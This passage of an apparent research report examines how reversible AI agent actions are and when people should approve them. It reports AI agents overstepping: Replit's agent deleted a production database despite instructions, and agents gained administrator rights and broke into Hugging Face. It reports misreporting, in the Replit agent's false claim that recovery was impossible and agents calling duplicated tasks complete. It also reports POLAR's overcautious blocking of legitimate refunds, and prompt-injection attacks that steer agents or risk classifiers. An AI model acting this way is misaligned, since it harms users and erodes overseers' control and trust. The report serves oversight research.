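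| 10 | Deleting the second record | R1 with a full copy the retailer can write back, R3 if only the vendor can restore it, R4 with no copy |
| 12 | Emailing the customer | R4 |

The email stays in R4 even if the retailer's mail program has a recall button, because Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery to an outsider as irreversible. The deletion is harder to place because the daughter may try to log in before anyone restores her record, which would rule out R1 on a strict reading of the third condition. Waghmare and Sufi disregard incidental notifications and consider only whether the operator can recover the data, but they acknowledge that a stricter reader could put such actions in a higher class.

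### The same tool can do different things

A tool called "run query" can count customer records or delete them, depending on the text the agent passes to it. The classifier therefore gives each tool the class of its broadest effect and lowers that class only for arguments that match a narrowly defined safe form. Looking for dangerous words isn't enough, because even a database command that begins with SELECT, which normally just reads data, can call a function that changes something.

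How an action is classified can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Fetching a web page, which looks like a read, can send a customer's details to whoever runs the site if the requested address contains them. Once an agent has read any data, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard treats such a fetch as R4 unless the operator has approved the destination.

Whether an action can be undone sometimes depends on the program it acts on. In browser tests, Chromium and Firefox restored an unsaved draft in a plain text box when the tester reopened the closed tab, while Safari restored the box empty. None of the three recovered an unsaved draft in a rich-text editor. The settings and test methods differed, so this isn't a fair comparison of browsers, but no single label for "close tab" would fit all these cases.

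### Undoing the agent's work without undoing a colleague's

Restoring even a complete saved copy can be dangerous. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent's tool edit four small text files, changed the files again as a colleague might, and then tried three ways of removing the agent's edit.

| Later change by a colleague | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has changed the file since | Merge the versions |
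|---|---|---|---|
| None | Works | Works | Works |
| In another paragraph | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Removes the agent's edit and keeps the colleague's |
| On the same line | Erases the colleague's work | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

All four files gave the same results. Restoring the saved copy brings back the earlier state exactly, so it destroys everything that came after. The two cautious methods sometimes leave the mistake in place for a person to fix.

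Tests with Git, a program that records versions of code, showed a flaw in one of the draft ratings. It listed a commit (a saved set of changes) as restorable, and the documented undo worked for ordinary commits. When the commit completed a merge of two lines of work, however, the undo restored the files but not Git's record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had committed something after the agent, the undo removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's there.

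In SQLite, undoing an agent's creation of a table by dropping the table also erased a row that someone had since added. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent acted, so a before-and-after comparison would have shown a perfect recovery. A safer method is to save the old value and write it back only if the record still holds what the agent wrote. This method restored the old value when nobody else had changed the row and did nothing when somebody had.

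Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims about recovery, and they made the changes one at a time, so the tests don't show how often recovery works in practice. The test program also supplied the saved copies and did the merging, because the classifier only checks that someone has confirmed a copy exists.

### How far to trust the labels

The draft ratings cover 536 tools on 20 Model Context Protocol servers. Of these tools, 333 are rated R0, 115 are rated R4, and only 88 are in the three classes between.

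The protocol already lets developers attach hints to a tool, such as whether it is read-only, is destructive or reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi used a fixed rule to translate these hints into their own classes. For 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, the resulting class differed from the draft rating. It was higher than the draft rating for 85 tools and lower for 33. Some disagreement was inevitable because the rule cannot produce an R2. Ten cases look more serious because tools marked read-only in the hints were rated irreversible in the draft.

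If the retailer asked a person about every tool rated R2 or higher, using the hints instead of the draft ratings would change the decision for 61 tools. The retailer would no longer ask about 20 tools with draft ratings of R2 or higher, and would start asking about 41 with lower draft ratings.

It isn't clear which set of labels is more accurate. AI tools helped draft the ratings, and only Sufi, one of the two co-authors, reviewed a sample of them. He rated 148 tools, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed, and agreed with the draft on 75. Agreement was lowest for R1 (restorable), a rating he kept for only one of the 31 tools that had it in the draft. He rated the other 30 higher, often because he assumed that an outsider might see the change or that recovery would need somebody's help.

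This is a problem for anyone who wants to let agents take restorable actions on their own. The classifier also passed all 738 checks of its rules, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from those same rules, so the checks show only that it applies the labels consistently, not that the labels are right.

### Measuring what an action puts out of reach

An older approach tries to calculate the damage and needs no labels. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, worked on agents that learn by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. They subtracted a penalty from the reward according to how many states of the world the agent had put out of reach:

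*d*(*s*; *s*′) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s*′; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

The sum runs over every state *x* in *S*, the set of possible states. The actual state is *s*, and *s*′ is the baseline it is compared with. *R*(*s*; *x*) measures how easily the agent can get from *s* to *x*. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can get there and 0 if it can't.

Suppose a database has three customer records, each either present or deleted, and no backup. It has 2³ = 8 possible states, and the agent can reach all of them before it deletes anything. After it deletes one record, it can reach only the four states in which that record is gone. The penalty is the share of states it can no longer reach, which is 4/8. After it deletes all three, it can reach only one state, and the penalty is 7/8. If the agent could restore the records from a backup, the penalty would be zero.

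A cruder measure checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline. It gives the maximum penalty of 1 for deleting one record and for deleting all three, so an agent that has already deleted one has no reason to spare the rest. Relative reachability does penalize each further deletion, but by less each time. In the database example, the penalty after *k* deletions is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. This reaches 0.999 after ten, so deleting an eleventh customer's record adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which again requires human judgment.

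The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things. In one simulated world, such an agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. An agent that restores an old file over a colleague's edits makes much the same mistake.

They also tried comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collected the reward, then put the vase back to break, because it would have broken if the agent had never acted. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that step avoided both problems.

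The exact calculation requires computing the reachability between every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues say it isn't practical beyond small grid worlds. A shop with 1,000 records, each either present or deleted, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible states.

### Searching for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem manageable by checking only whether the agent's tools can reverse an action. For every tool that changes something, a person first records which other tool reverses it and under what conditions. Before the agent makes a call, POLAR looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse it and scores each step.

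| How the person has described the action | Score |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | The person's confidence in the entry, *w* |
| Another tool reverses it while some condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at a loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| It uses something up for good | 0 |
| It affects an outside party | 0 |

The sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80. Suppose the retailer's engineer is 95% confident that placing an order again makes up for cancelling it, and estimates the loss at 10%. The score is 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, so the cancellation goes ahead. If the same proposal also sends an email, the score is zero, so POLAR blocks the call.

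Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on customer service tasks in three fields, using six fairly small models. The average task reward, which runs from 0 to 1, rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and field. On airline tasks, it rose by 0.11 to 0.18 for four of the six models. On retail tasks, it mostly fell, dropping from 0.455 to 0.213 for GPT-OSS-120B. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, even though customers can reasonably request them.

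The experiment also gives little evidence that searching for reversals helped. On the airline tasks, the team ran one model with a cut-down version of the system that had no usable reversals and so refused nearly every change. This version gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The two results came from separate runs and their error ranges overlap, so the experiment doesn't show whether searching for reversals works any better than blanket refusal.

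POLAR's scores are also untested as predictions, because nobody carried out the reversing sequences. The Git undo also seemed sound in theory, but it failed during a merge. The reward measures whether the agent did the task, so it can't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

### When the best available remedy is compensation

A lot of business software compensates for completed steps instead of restoring an earlier state. In 1987 the database researchers Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, a long job in which each step takes effect immediately and has a compensating step prepared in advance. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies the idea to teams of agents. If steps *T*₁ and *T*₂ succeed and *T*₃ fails, the system runs the compensations for the first two in reverse order, *C*₂ and then *C*₁.

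For a trip, that might mean booking a flight and a hotel, failing to get a train, and then cancelling the hotel and the flight. Chang and Geng describe this as a return to the original state, but their specification cancels the flight "with applicable fees". The traveller loses money, so this is R2 in the classes above. Chang and Geng tested the system on four scheduling puzzles, such as getting a family home in time for Thanksgiving dinner, and no agent had to cancel a real booking.

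Sagas suit failures that the software can detect, such as a sold-out train. In the mother and daughter's case, every step succeeds, so nothing triggers the compensating steps until somebody complains. The retailer can still follow one practice from sagas, which is to identify an action's compensating step before taking the action. The best it could prepare for the email is an apology, which is a good reason to send the email last.

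### One refund that happens twice

The five classes describe what happens when a call works as requested. When a call goes wrong, an agent that retries it can repeat an action it has already taken. Even a single copy of the records agent can issue a refund twice if a bad connection keeps it from learning that the first refund went through.

Suppose the agent asks for the $80 refund and gets no answer. The payment service may never have received the request, may have paid and lost the reply, or may still be working on it. If the agent asks again, the customer might receive $160.

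In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on faults like these in six simulated services, over 25,930 runs. These are the results for the six strongest models, which were told to do everything exactly once.

| Fault | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still in progress when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
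| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

In the first case, a careful agent checks the payment history, finds the refund and stops. In the second, it finds nothing and tries again, and then the original request also goes through.

Li proves that no amount of checking can prevent duplicate refunds when a request may have been either lost or delayed. Until a delayed refund appears, the history looks the same as if the request had been lost, so an agent that would retry after a lost request will also retry after a long enough delay. Waiting works if the service promises to finish within a known time. With simulated delays of up to two hours, agents that waited an hour still produced duplicates in 16% of runs. In the third case, the agent sees no error, so it has no reason to check.

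The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the agent sends with the request. The service acts on each key only once, however many copies of the request arrive. When Li let every service accept keys, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that had left the key off the first request or made up a new one for the second.

Li's simulated billing service accepted keys for charges from the start, so most of the duplicates were actions without keys, such as emails and support tickets. A retailer whose payment provider supports keys may therefore be more likely to send an email twice than to issue a refund twice. Li caused the faults on purpose, so these figures don't measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary use.

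The strongest models produced fewer duplicates when they had no way to check the result (13%) than when they could check it immediately (28%), because without a way to check they usually asked a human operator. Across all but one of the models, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

### A database that wasn't lost

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the SaaStr community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He claimed that the agent had deleted a database even though he had told it not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one in live use.

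Accounts of the recovery differ. LatestLY reproduces an 18 July post in which Lemkin wrote that Replit had told him a rollback was impossible, but that the rollback had then worked. Fortune (2025) attributes the claim to the agent and says that Lemkin recovered the data manually. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that he could not roll back, which his own post contradicts, but it also reports Masad's statement that the company had backups. The evidence therefore suggests that the deletion was real but recoverable, and that the agent was wrong to say it could not be undone.

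The Stack points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. But the passage it quotes is about the development environment, and Lemkin had lost production data, so his doubt was understandable.

Here the agent was too pessimistic, which can do damage if the owner starts rebuilding from scratch or gives up on data that still exists. The opposite mistake is probably worse, since an agent that wrongly assumes there is a backup may delete data it expects to recover. In both cases the operator needs to have tested the restore procedure beforehand and shouldn't rely on the agent's claim.

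Fortune reports that Replit responded with better rollback, a planning-only mode for the agent, and automatic separation of development and production databases. The separation is the most reassuring for accidents during development, because it doesn't depend on anyone being right about backups.

### Recognising a risk-bearing step

Recovery is only one thing to check before letting an agent act. The retailer could ask four questions about each proposed step to identify the risky ones.

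1. **Recovery:** does the retailer have a saved copy, the authority to write it back, and a procedure it has tried that wouldn't erase anyone's later work?
2. **Disclosure:** will anyone outside the company learn something they didn't know?
3. **New authority:** will the agent be able to do or reach something afterwards that it couldn't before?
4. **Size of harm:** what is the worst that could happen before somebody notices and puts it right?

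A program can answer parts of these questions in advance. It can check whether a copy exists, whether an address is outside the company, whether a call changes access rights and whether a refund exceeds a set amount. It can't determine from the call that the second record belongs to a daughter. When it has no answer, the safe choice is to treat the step as risky, though staff will then have to answer more questions.

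Actions that give an agent new authority need a separate test because they can look harmless on the others. If the records agent obtains an administrator's password, no data has changed and the retailer can revoke the password in a minute, but the agent may need only a few seconds to use it. In OpenAI's case, the agents gained administrator rights on the package server about two weeks before they broke into Hugging Face.

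Whether an irreversible action needs a person's approval can depend on how much harm it could do. A routine order confirmation can't be unsent, but a person who had to approve each one would soon stop reading them. An email to an address that two customers share can't be unsent either, and it may need approval because it could reveal to one customer where the other now lives.

A reversible action can also do a lot of damage before anyone reverses it. Suppose a pharmacy's AI agent suspends the wrong customer's account on a Friday evening, and staff restore every field on Monday. The customer will still have been unable to order her insulin all weekend.

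## Why not ask a person to approve every step?

If a program can't reliably tell which steps are risky, the retailer could have someone approve all twelve steps of the refund ticket. This is tedious, but there are good reasons to do it.

### The case for asking every time

A system that asks a person to approve every step needs no list of risky steps. Such lists are hard to get right, as Sufi found when he kept only one of 31 "restorable" ratings, and they depend on who writes them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers and judge 125 actions by a coding agent. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 safe, and the cautious one only 45. A model playing a role is a poor substitute for a person, but real managers could easily disagree as much.

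Asking a person to approve every step also covers steps that look harmless. The ticket agent's summary at step 3 is a message to another agent, so a system that asks for approval only before refunds, deletions and emails would let it through. A person reviewing that message could compare it with the ticket, notice that the customer only *seemed* to have two accounts, and correct one sentence before any agent acted on it.

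Catching a mistake early also saves work. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, had 48 people supervise simulated agents that made mistakes while shopping, editing images and playing a cooking game. People finished 13.54% faster when the system asked them to check at chosen points along the way than when they checked only at the end, and 81% preferred the checks along the way. A person who finds an error at the end has to trace it back through the run, and the agent then has to redo everything after it. The experiment didn't include approval at every step, and one person in the preliminary interviews said they would rather do the task themselves than check each step. But people in those interviews wanted more checks when the agent was less accurate. That is a reason to check a new system often while its accuracy is unknown.

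*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the best direct evidence for asking every time. In the study, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The user's task required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond it, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. For another group, a model let 8 required actions through and asked about the other 10. The last group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

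| Who decides when to ask | People | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the system always asks | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The user, through rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The difference between the top two groups could easily be due to chance, but the difference between the top and bottom groups is statistically reliable. It is also the opposite of what we would expect if extra prompts quickly wore people out. People who saw all 18 prompts approved 40% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 67% for people who had written their own rules and saw fewer prompts. Yan can't explain the difference, and the people with rules saw only the actions that their rules required them to review.

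Nobody's real money or messages were at stake, and 18 prompts is few for a day. Some of the approvals may also have been sensible. For example, most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and though they hadn't requested the call, they might well have welcomed it. Even so, for a short job, asking every time did at least as well as the alternatives.

### What it costs in time

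Yan's participants took about eight seconds per decision. At that speed, reviewing all 12,000 of the retailer's daily decisions would take about 27 hours of staff time. Reviewing only the 3,000 refunds, deletions and emails would take under seven. But eight seconds is probably too short to open two customer records and compare the first names. At a minute per decision, the retailer would need 25 people working eight-hour days to review all 12,000.

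The agents also have to wait for an answer. If a reviewer takes five minutes to reach each request, the waits add an hour to a twelve-step ticket. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that programmers can't start a large task and walk away if they have to approve every file change and command.

### What people do with the prompts

Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing the prompts with an automated check for most subscribers. The users in Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use therefore started with approval at every step and could turn it off.

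Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, they may also have been doing harder tasks that needed more of their input. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), so the interruption rate isn't a good measure of how often users prevented harm.

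The estimate that 0.8% of tool calls were irreversible comes from the same study's sample of other companies' agents, in which 73% of calls appeared to have some human involvement. Claude judged involvement from each call, its instructions and the conversation so far. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from inspecting the underlying data, but they validated the method on internal data where they could. They found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so 73% is an upper bound. It also isn't an approval rate, since a person can be involved in a conversation without approving any particular call.

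The share of jobs that include an irreversible call may differ from the 0.8% of calls that were irreversible. Anthropic sampled individual calls, so a coding job with 300 file edits carries far more weight than a job that sends one email. If irreversible calls were spread evenly, which is probably not the case, about a third of 50-call jobs would contain at least one. Claude also couldn't always distinguish real actions from tests.

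Anthropic concludes that rules requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". The company sells agents, so it has an interest in fewer interruptions, and its study didn't measure how much harm the approvals prevented. But the data show that many people stop approving each step once they have the choice.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and users' files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. If the retailer requires approval at every step but lets busy staff turn it off, it may end up with no approvals.

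### Do people read what they approve?

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic gave in an earlier post. A careful reviewer would also approve almost everything if almost everything were safe, so the high rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 8 of every 1,000 calls deserved a refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.2%. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which is better evidence of carelessness with the prompts, though people may reject a plan because they would like a different approach.

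Anthropic tested whether people notice dangerous requests. In the study, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the real command in one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but most of the failure came before fatigue could set in, since about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Asking fewer questions might help somewhat, but it wouldn't by itself make these testers good reviewers.

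Anthropic ran the study while preparing to replace manual prompts, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. If the timing of the dangerous command wasn't random, testers who had already seen 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Still, it is hard to attribute an 86% failure rate to these limitations alone when the commands were chosen to be obviously dangerous.

Surveys of working programmers give a less extreme but similar picture. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was nearly as high (61%) among developers who carefully checked the code that agents wrote. It was higher among those who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents (70%) than among those who didn't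 (43%), perhaps because they used agents more, although the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used them. The developers were reporting their own habits, and the survey didn't test whether the number of prompts caused those habits. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar prompts, sometimes because they were tired or had a deadline.

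Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it. Unlike approval fatigue, it can affect the first request. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. When they missed defects, they were often highly confident. A clearer display may not fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that spelled out the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were no more accurate.

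Researchers knew about both problems long before language models. Wu and colleagues cite work showing that people pay less attention to computer warnings as the warnings repeat. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites a review that found that wrong advice from clinical software leads people to make the wrong decision. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review of aviation, medicine and the military, which found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot else to think about.

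*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. The evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, so the retailer's staff may do better than paid testers. But the staff could also get worse with time. Reid and colleagues (2025) warn that people who only supervise a task gradually lose the skill to judge it.

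### When is a request worth making?

If Anthropic's figure of 0.8% is right, about 8 of every 1,000 tool calls are irreversible, so a person who approves every call must also review the other 992. Most irreversible actions are also fine. If we assume that one in ten is a mistake, a reviewer sees a harmful one about once in 1,250 requests, or once in nearly three hours at eight seconds per request.

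Whether a particular request is worth making depends on what the reviewer could prevent. The system should ask when

*p* × *h* × *d* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *h* is the harm that approval could prevent, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the problem, and *c* is the cost of asking, including the delay. The retailer might work this out as follows. Every value here is assumed, and *c* is $0.50.

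| Step | *p* | *h* | *d* | *p* × *h* × *d* | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the refund policy | 0.01% | $80 | 50% | $0.004 | No |
| Refund $80 | 2% | $80 | 50% | $0.80 | Yes |
| Delete a customer record | 2% | $300 | 50% | $3.00 | Yes |
| Email a customer | 1% | $1,000 | 50% | $5.00 | Yes |

An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* makes a similar distinction without a calculation. He relies on the automated check for all of his own coding, but goes back to checking each item himself when Claude reviews other people's code for him.

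The results depend heavily on *d*. If the retailer's reviewers caught only 13.6% of problems, as Anthropic's testers did, asking about the refund would prevent about $0.22 of harm on average, less than it costs to ask. Asking about the deletion and the email would still be worthwhile.

The rule also treats each request as if it had no effect on the others. If *d* falls as the number of requests rises, each extra request makes the reviewer less likely to catch a problem in all the rest. Let *H* be the total of *p* × *h* over the other requests the reviewer handles. Without the extra request, they prevent *d* × *H* of harm. If the extra request lowers *d* by a small amount Δ, they prevent Δ × *H* less. The extra request is therefore worth making only if

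*p* × *h* × *d* > *c* + Δ × *H*,

where *d* is now the lower value.

Suppose a reviewer already has 80 emails to approve, each with an expected harm of $10 (1% of $1,000), so *H* is $800. If one more request lowers *d* by a tenth of a percentage point, to 50%, it adds 0.001 × $800 = $0.80 of harm that the reviewer would otherwise have prevented. The request is then worth making only if it prevents more than $1.30 of harm. The deletion still meets that threshold, but the refund no longer does. The tenth of a point is also an assumption. In Anthropic's experiment, a fall from 17% to 5% over about 50 prompts would be roughly a quarter of a point per prompt, but one experiment isn't enough to set a general rate.

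Turan simulated this effect on the 125 coding actions. In one version, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request until reliability reaches 20%. When the system asked about every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it asked about 64% of actions, the best rate in the simulation, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The simulation assumes this fatigue curve, so it isn't evidence that real reviewers tire this way. The best rate was far more than "a few steps" because about two-thirds of the actions in the set were dangerous by design.

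### When asking every time is still right

The argument for asking less often depends on most steps being fairly harmless. If almost any step could do severe damage, *p* × *h* × *d* may exceed the burden of asking nearly every time, even with a mediocre reviewer. In another part of his analysis, where the reviewer never tires and missing one of the most dangerous actions carries 50 times the penalty of a false alarm, Turan found that asking about almost everything gave the lowest total penalty. Anthropic still advises people to review Claude's actions themselves during high-stakes changes to live systems.

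It also depends on estimates of *p* and *h*, which the retailer can't make on its first day. To get some idea of where its agents go wrong, it could have staff approve every step of the first 50 tickets. Those 600 decisions would take about 80 minutes at eight seconds each, or ten hours at a minute each. Splitting the work between several people would reduce the effect of fatigue.

Asking less often won't help reviewers catch a problem that the prompt doesn't show. In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do to the user's files. One prompt asked for permission to run a setup script without showing what the script contained. Similarly, even a well-rested reviewer won't spot the daughter's account if the retailer's prompt for step 10 shows only a record number.

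Requiring approval only for refunds, deletions and emails could still take too many reviewers. If each reviewer handled at most 50 requests a day, the retailer would need 240 reviewers to approve every step and 60 to approve just the 3,000 refunds, deletions and emails. It would therefore have to let most of those through without approval too.

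## Where should a person be asked, and does it work?

The retailer can't employ enough people to review 3,000 requests a day. It can cut the number by putting the refund, the deletion and the email for each ticket into one request, and by letting a program approve the tickets that raise no doubts.

### One stop for the refund ticket

The best place to stop and ask a person is between steps 8 and 9. By then the records agent has read both customer records, the payment history and the refund policy, but no money has moved. The agents prepare the refund, the deletion and the email as drafts, and a person decides on all three. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts and staged execution where possible. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people judge related actions better when they can review them together.

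Stopping for review at step 3 would be too early, because the reviewer would see a request to remove a duplicate account before anyone had opened the accounts. Step 10 would be too late, because it comes after the refund.

The retailer might use these rules to decide which tickets need the stop.

| Step | When the system asks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4–8: reads | Never | They change nothing |
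| 3, 11: messages between agents | Never | The reviewer will see the original ticket as well as the summary |
| 9: refund | If the two charges have different order numbers | They may be two real purchases |
| 10: deletion | If the names on the two records differ | They may belong to two people |
| 12: email | If more than one customer uses the address | Nobody can unsend it |
| Any request for new access | Always | The agent could use the access for much more than this ticket |

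Three of these rules would send the mother and daughter's ticket to a person, but only because whoever wrote them had thought of shared addresses. The agent should deactivate the second record for 30 days instead of deleting it, so that staff can restore it if the rules miss something.

One request per ticket would mean 1,000 requests a day, which would take 20 reviewers handling 50 each. If the rules cleared nine tickets in ten, which is only a guess, two reviewers could handle the remaining 100.

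### Guidance on when to ask

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has two different rules for when a person should be asked. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets agents read freely but sends even low-risk changes to a reviewer, with stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* lets agents take low-risk, reversible actions alone and medium-risk ones if an operator knows about them. It requires approval only for actions that are high-risk or irreversible. Marking the customer's ticket as resolved would need a reviewer under the first document but probably not under the second. Neither document gives evidence for its rule, and AWS sells the tools it recommends.

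The second rule suits the retailer better because it produces fewer requests. But it works only if the retailer knows which actions are reversible, and Sufi's review of the draft ratings showed that this is hard to judge.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a simpler rule for agents that run scientific computations. Reading never needs approval. By default, an agent may also change files in the user's own project, but it must ask before riskier changes and before submitting any workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Requiring approval for workflows makes sense because submitting one starts a set of computing jobs.

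AWS also warns against letting a language model sort actions by risk if it reads the same untrusted content as the agent. A customer could write a ticket that causes the model to classify a large refund as routine. Fixed rules, such as comparing two order numbers, don't have this weakness.

### A finer rule that asked just as often

In theory, the five reversibility classes reduce approval requests, because an agent can make restorable changes without asking. Waghmare and Sufi tested this on their recorded runs by counting how often different rules would have stopped the agent. They also replayed 949 runs that contained planted malicious instructions. The attack reached its goal in 47, and they could link it to a particular action in 29.

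| Rule | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Share of 8,761 calls | Attack actions stopped for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 1,087 | 12.4% | 9 of 29 |
| Ask about everything except reads | 1,895 | 21.6% | 18 of 29 |
| Ask by reversibility class, and treat web reading as a possible leak | 1,904 | 21.7% | 29 of 29 |
| Ask by reversibility class, and treat web reading as an ordinary read | 1,891 | 21.6% | 18 of 29 |

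The finer rule produced nine more requests than the simple one. Saving a copy before eligible file changes, so that the agent could make them without asking, would have removed only one of the 1,904 requests. The rule that asked only about high-severity actions cut requests by 43%, but it stopped half as many attack actions as the simple rule.

The finer rule caught 11 more attack actions than the simple read/write rule, all of them web fetches that could leak data the agent had already read. Adding the same check to the simple rule would probably give most of this benefit.

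These are projected requests, and no person answered them. A score of 29 out of 29 means a reviewer would have had 29 chances to refuse, but it doesn't show how many attacks she would have prevented. The replay also kept counting past points where a refusal would have changed the rest of the run.

### Well-placed questions with poor answers

In the simulated day that Yan studied, the model used to decide when to seek human approval flagged every unrequested action, but people still approved 46% of them. Placing the approval requests better couldn't have prevented any of these approvals, since the system had already stopped and asked.

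The people who wrote their own rules mostly put off the decision, choosing "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, people approved 133, and the other 15 ran automatically.

The clearest case is private data, where a "never" rule would have blocked every unrequested read without blocking anything the task needed, but only 10 of 35 people chose that rule. People chose without knowing what would happen that day, so "ask" may have seemed the cautious choice.

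The retailer knows its own business better than these people knew their simulated day. If it would always refuse an action, such as emailing a customer's details to an address that isn't on file, it should forbid that action rather than rely on a reviewer to refuse it.

### What the reviewer sees

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) tests how much the content of an approval request matters. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A malicious note leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send this file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name are all fine, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing what the user originally said and where the file's contents came from.

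They assigned 80 volunteers to one of four ways of presenting such requests. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
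| The same facts, organised around a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Adding a statement of the combined effect may have reduced harmful approvals further, by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with or without the statement. Half of the requests in the study were harmful. Real reviewers would see a far smaller share, which might make them less alert.

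At these refusal rates, the 29 stops in the replay would have prevented about 13 attacks if reviewers saw the short description and about 22 if they saw the fullest version. This is only an illustration because the tasks were different, but it suggests that the wording of a request can matter as much as its placement.

Call the mother Ruth Hale and the daughter Emma Hale. The retailer's request might read:

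> Refund $80 for order 5521. Deactivate Emma Hale's account, which has one order. Send the confirmation to an address that Ruth Hale's account also uses. The customer wrote that she "seems to" have two accounts. Nobody has confirmed that both belong to her.

A program should fill in these facts from the ticket, the database and the pending tool calls. Hossain and colleagues likewise take their facts from a monitor that records what the agent did, never from the agent's own account. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations, so a reviewer who relied on it would sometimes see a reassuring but incomplete request.

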